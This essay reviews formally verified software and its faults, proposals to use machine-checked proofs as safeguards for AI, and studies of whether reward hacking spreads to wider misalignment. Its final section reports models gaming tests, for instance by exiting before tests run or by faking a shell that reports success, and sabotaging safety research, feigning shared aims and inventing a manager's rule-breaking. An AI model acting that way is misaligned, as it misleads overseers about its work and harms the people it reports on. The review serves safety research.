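In early 2026, a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes it as proved "for every possible input". The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never changed its input would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method and passed a test suite.

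The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt that April to break lean-zip. Its author gave a Claude agent the code without the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't know it was verified. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in many altered inputs and watch for failures. They ran the library more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

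They exposed two faults. The first was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte ZIP file can give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the reader crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the size of each array it creates. If the requested size is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to about 23, and the program then writes far more data than the reserved space can hold. Every version of Lean released by then had this bug.

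The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code. The proofs probably contributed little to this result, because Lean prevents most such errors in unverified programs too. The theorem rules out a different error, in which a file comes back changed, and tools that look for crashes and memory errors can easily miss it.

Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes a smaller project at the company Runtime Verification. It concerns the part of Linux that reads the description a USB camera sends about its video formats. The C code used to count the entries in order to reserve memory, and could then write more entries than it had counted. Attackers had used this bug to unlock phones. With help from language models at every step, the company rewrote the parser in safe Rust, which prevents a program from writing outside its own memory. By August 2026, the evidence for the new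 version was as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No input causes undefined behavior, such as a write outside the reserved memory | Lean proof, although safe Rust already guarantees much of this |
| The count is never lower than the number of entries written | Lean proof |
| The parser never aborts on a well-formed description | Incomplete proof, with four lemmas missing |
| The Rust version behaves like the C version | 54,019 test runs without a difference |

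The two versions also share a bug. Both calculate the size of a video frame by multiplying bits per pixel, width and height in 32-bit arithmetic, then dividing by 8. For a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is 2³², which wraps around to 0. The driver then records a frame size of zero, and camera setup fails. Comparing the versions could not reveal this bug, and neither proved property concerns the frame size. The team noticed it while investigating a mismatch they had caused by compiling the C code with the wrong settings.

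### Verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptography has the longest record of verified code in everyday use. Firefox and Linux include code from HACL*, a library of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews the library's nine years in use. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code around the algorithms, for instance on types of computer the developers had not tested.

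Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also makes a newer library, libcrux. He wrote that several bugs had been found in it, but none in the verified code. In reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reported three bugs in that code. They concern ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers.

The simplest bug was a rounding error in the specification. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead added 1,664, the constant for the reverse operation. For d = 1 and y = 0, its formula gave 832 instead of 0. The second bug was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which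 can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit.

The code that users run was correct in all three places, so a completed proof would have exposed the mismatches. But the build settings skipped the relevant proofs by default, while the project's status page listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification before the developers accept any change. Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that turned on the proofs classed as slow, which include the one with the false lemma. The firm is in an open dispute with Cryspen, which is a reason for caution about its account of motives, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

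*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a longer study from the same firm, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ greatly in how clearly they document what is proved and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

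Verification has also found bugs in the code itself. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one in the Rust version of a hash function in Microsoft's SymCrypt library. When a caller requested the output in several pieces, some bytes could be wrong. The SymCrypt team found the same bug independently by comparing the code's output with that of another implementation.

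AI has made it much cheaper to add proofs to existing libraries. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for the library curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing any executable code. The library's developers had needed three people for five months to do this. The proofs cover the results of the calculations but not side channels such as timing.

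### Testing production code against a verified model

Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Its developers wrote a simple model of it in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as that Cedar always denies a request if any rule forbids it. Customers run a separate version in Rust, which is about ten times as long as the model. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that the tools for verifying Rust directly could not yet handle this kind of code, and that few programmers could maintain a production system written in Lean.

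To connect the two versions, the developers generate millions of random rules and requests every day, run them through both and investigate any difference. They also test parts the model leaves out, such as the parser. By 2024, work on the proofs had revealed four bugs in the component that checks rules for type errors, one of which could have made it run forever. Testing had revealed 21 more, ten of them through comparisons with the model.

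The proofs are about the model, so they apply to the Rust code only as far as testing shows that the code matches it. Even millions of random tests may miss the unusual inputs that an attacker would look for.

### Where the faults were

The table shows the number of faults in four of these cases. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and later bugs, and it classifies Verdi's stack overflow as a fault in unverified code, as Fonseca and colleagues do.

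| Software | Proved code | Specifications, proofs and tools | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested in 2011 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Fonseca and colleagues offer a good explanation for the zeros. A fault can survive in proved code only if the specification or verifier also has an error that happens to hide it. In libcrux the specification was wrong but the code was right, so there was no fault to hide. This protection is weaker when the program and the standard it has to meet come from the same source. The Rust parser, for example, had to agree with the C code, so it inherited the faulty calculation.

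Users depend on all of the unverified code, which has no such protection. In SWE-Proof, models similarly proved a small program correct but failed to repair the project it described. One response is to extend the proof to more of the code. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a whole program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, for any responses that a formal model of Linux allows. Such a proof could have exposed Verdi's crash on partial requests if the model included partial reads. Users then have to trust the models of Linux and the processor.

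These cases can't provide a failure rate for verified software. They are few, several became known because someone found a bug, and the searches for bugs differed greatly in length and method. Lean-zip and the Linux parser are also too new to have much of a record. A fair comparison with unverified software would need an unverified version of the same program, built by an equally skilled team with the same budget.

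The closest example is the engine that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud services, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the original Java engine with one written and verified in Dafny. Throughout 2023, Amazon ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests. The comparison revealed cases the specification had missed, and removing the differences took eight versions. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic, and Amazon put it into service in 2024 without incident.

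Amazon's new engine is three times as fast as the old one, so verified code need not be as slow as the Dafny programs that language models wrote for programming contests. But the comparison doesn't show that the new engine is more reliable. Amazon built it to reproduce the old engine's decisions, and the old engine had made the same 10¹⁵ decisions without a proof. Amazon mainly wanted to make later changes safely, so a record of those changes would be a better test of what the proof adds.

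## Formal checking as a safeguard for AI systems: the arguments

When people searched verified software for faults, most of the ones they found were outside the proved code. Some researchers want to use proofs to get the same protection against AI systems that nobody fully understands or trusts. The AI would have to supply a proof that its code or next action is safe, and nothing would run until a simple checker had accepted the proof.

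### The case for requiring proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out that finding a proof may take superhuman skill, but a checker for the proof system Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem, so if the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether the system is honest. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. People control the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out.

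Each program would carry its proof, and secure hardware would not run a program without one. Tegmark and Omohundro consider how this would work against a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. Graphics processors would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. The attackers would have to defeat all these checks.

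They would extract the method a neural network has learned and verify it as ordinary code, because they don't expect anyone to verify a large network directly. Networks are good at learning, but ordinary code can carry out a method once a network has learned it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success with addition, which is far simpler than the full range of what a language model does. An automated tool worked out how a network added numbers and rewrote the method in Python, and his team then used Dafny to prove that it adds any numbers correctly.

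Their paper calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way. This is correct for a fully specified machine, because checking every state is itself a proof. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have no proof short enough to write down.

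In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more flexible version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

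For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other drivers under stated conditions. Monitors would check during the journey that those conditions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over and follow a shorter list of rules.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per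 cent.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to people requires simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect simulator would need starting data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does.

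A reader replied to Dickson that the proposal was much narrower: a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That version is feasible because the machine only has to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof can establish that it never makes a sequence on the list. However, the list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of, and a customer could order harmless-looking pieces from several machines. Tegmark and Omohundro also want design software to withhold anything not "provably safe for humans", and a proof of that would have to account for human biology.

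Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the wider objection by putting the model's uncertainty into the guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent. With an ε of one in a thousand, it is only 37 per cent, although the proof is equally valid. Using the formula also requires a trustworthy value for ε, which has to come from observation. For people and other systems too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a whole set of possible behaviors and proving safety for all of them. The set has to include what people really do but be narrow enough that the AI can still act.

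They also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is not fully convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dickson could agree with this, because he accepts rough estimates of failure rates but objects to calling them guarantees.

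In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable rather than having to verify existing ones, just as programmers avoid the halting problem by writing programs they can prove will stop. This is his best reply, and it works for software and perhaps for locks or chips, but nobody can redesign the human body or a country's voters this way. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another commenter pointed out that knowing the laws isn't enough to work out how water freezes without consulting experiments.

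Even if a proof about a machine is correct, a buyer still needs to know whether it applies to the machine they have. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspection, and he notes that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro would use hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This protects a correctly built machine, but someone still has to confirm that it was built to the verified design.

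Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. AI now does help with proofs, as the one-dollar proofs of Rust programs show. Language models have since become much better at specifying small programs too, but that is only weak evidence that they can model a virus.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simple forms of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weak objection to proof-carrying code, because engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs, and a solution, once found, is always quick to check. The proposals depend on solutions being easier to check than to find.

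### Which behavior a specification can describe

A parser might read a message into an array `b`, where the first byte gives the length n of a name and the next n bytes are the name. If an attacker sends five bytes and the first one claims a length of 200, a careless parser reads far past the end of the message and may reveal whatever the memory there contains. A one-line specification forbids this by requiring every position k that the program reads to satisfy 0 ≤ k < `b.Length`. A parser meets this specification if it rejects empty messages and any message with n ≥ `b.Length`, because it then reads only positions 0 to n. A proof that the parser meets the specification covers every possible message, so it needs no model of the attacker.

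Now suppose the requirement is that a chatbot must not mislead its user. The user asks whether a drug is safe, and the chatbot answers that nobody died in the trial. That is true, but the trial had only 12 participants.

A specification might require every sentence to be true, but this would need a formal account of the facts and would still permit this answer. It might instead require that the user's beliefs become more accurate. That would need a model of what each user already knows and will infer, because the same answer may mislead a patient but not a doctor who knows how small the trial was. A third version forbids the chatbot to say anything it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. This version would also permit the answer about the trial.

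A developer could settle for a rule that software can check, such as requiring a chatbot to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation from an approved document. This would stop invented quotations, but a chatbot rewarded for following the rule could still quote selectively. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure of harm may track actual harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a system optimizes for the measure.

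The difficulty arises with software as well as with language and the physical world. A commenter under Dickson's post contrasts proving that a program has no buffer overflows with proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The difficulty depends on how much of the world outside the program the specification has to describe, and the second proof would have to account for every server the program might contact.

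| Requirement | What the specification has to describe | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A parser never reads outside its message | The program's own memory | The property, for every message |
| An AI agent contacts only approved addresses | Every route from the agent to the network | The property, if no route is missing |
| A synthesizer makes no listed pathogen | The order and the list | The property for the list, but not for new pathogens |
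| A self-driving car never hits a pedestrian | The car, its sensors, the road and people's movements | Safety within the model |
| A chatbot never misleads its user | The facts, and what each user believes and infers | Only narrower rules, such as accurate quotation |

### From gatekeepers to secure infrastructure

The largest project to grow out of these proposals is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme and was its first director. It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that showing this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

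ARIA acknowledges on its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run an equally capable model without one. In Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the new director considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and shifts the focus to making society more resilient. ARIA also moved £18 million from training specialized AI to building verification tools, because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

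ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Dalrymple, now an adviser, has suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine them.

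In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro similarly prioritized securing infrastructure against attack by AI. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge. His long-term design requires every AI to run on a single proven system. Tegmark has called for a law banning general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but doubts that they can replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who restricted themselves to verified systems would fall behind.

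The narrower programme avoids most of Dickson's objections because its specifications mainly concern software, but it also gives up much of the original promise. Even if a verified firewall keeps an AI out of a power station's computers, the AI could talk an operator into shutting the station down. For behaviour that no specification covers, people still have to rely on what the model learned in training.

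### Does learned cheating spread?

Training against a checker could worsen behavior that the specification doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it deceptive or malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published that November by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether reward hacking has the same effect.

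"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" describes an experiment in which researchers taught models ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in a prompt or by training them on invented documents. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, which the test software recorded as success. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where these tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Models given that prompt still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

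Three follow-ups in 2026 used models whose weights are public, and they disagree about how general the effect is.

| Experiment | Models | Wider misalignment after learning to cheat | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Strong and consistent | Prevented it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Inconsistent | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS | Almost none | Only the reverse tried |
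| Redwood Research | Llama 3.3 | Clear | Prevented it |

*Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports the replication, which was run at the UK AI Security Institute. The highest average score across six tests of misalignment was 14.8 per cent, and about 12 of those points came from one test. In that test, the model assists a trading firm and receives information that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model invented a violation in 71 per cent of trials. The largest model, however, became less misaligned in the same setting.

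In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) didn't tell their models how to cheat. The models discovered many ways themselves, including replacing the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. They also cheated on new coding tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero. Even telling a model that cheating was a sign of a "broken, misaligned model", and then rewarding it for cheating, changed almost nothing.

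The same two models did become misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that varied tasks taught the models separate tricks, whereas a few tricks that always work may teach a model to see itself as a cheat. They acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. One commenter reports that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished, which would make the effect look more general than it is.

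The most recent replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), uses more runs for each comparison. Jose and Stastny gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not when they closed the loopholes. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated.

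They also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers came to support this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with the documents only once in 126 times. A model's answers about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

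Models can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned reward hacking when 1 per cent of their fine-tuning examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of cheating in harmless tasks. The models then cheated in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned.

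No published experiment of this kind appears to have used a formal verifier as the reward. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof kernel is much harder to hack than a set of tests, because the model has to prove its program correct in every case. If so, training with a verifier should produce less cheating that could spread. But the proof only shows that the program meets the specification the model was given, and Tan's model earned full reward by exploiting weak specifications.

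It is hard to predict whether exploiting a weak specification would have the same side effects. Inoculation prompting works even though the model cheats in the same way with or without the prompt, which suggests that the side effects depend partly on how the model interprets its behavior. Writing `assume false;` is plainly a way around the task, like ending a program before the tests run. But returning zero when the specification asks only for a non-negative number breaks no stated rule, so a model might not treat it as cheating.

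Researchers could test whether weak specifications or a permissive verifier affect misalignment by training three copies of one model on the same Dafny tasks. The first copy would get faithful specifications, the second weak ones, and the third a verifier that accepts `assume`. All three would then take the misalignment tests. Each version would need several training runs, because results can vary with the random seed. When Golechha and colleagues trained their smallest model twice on the same tasks, changing only the seed, one copy framed the human manager in 65 per cent of trials and the other in 39 per cent.
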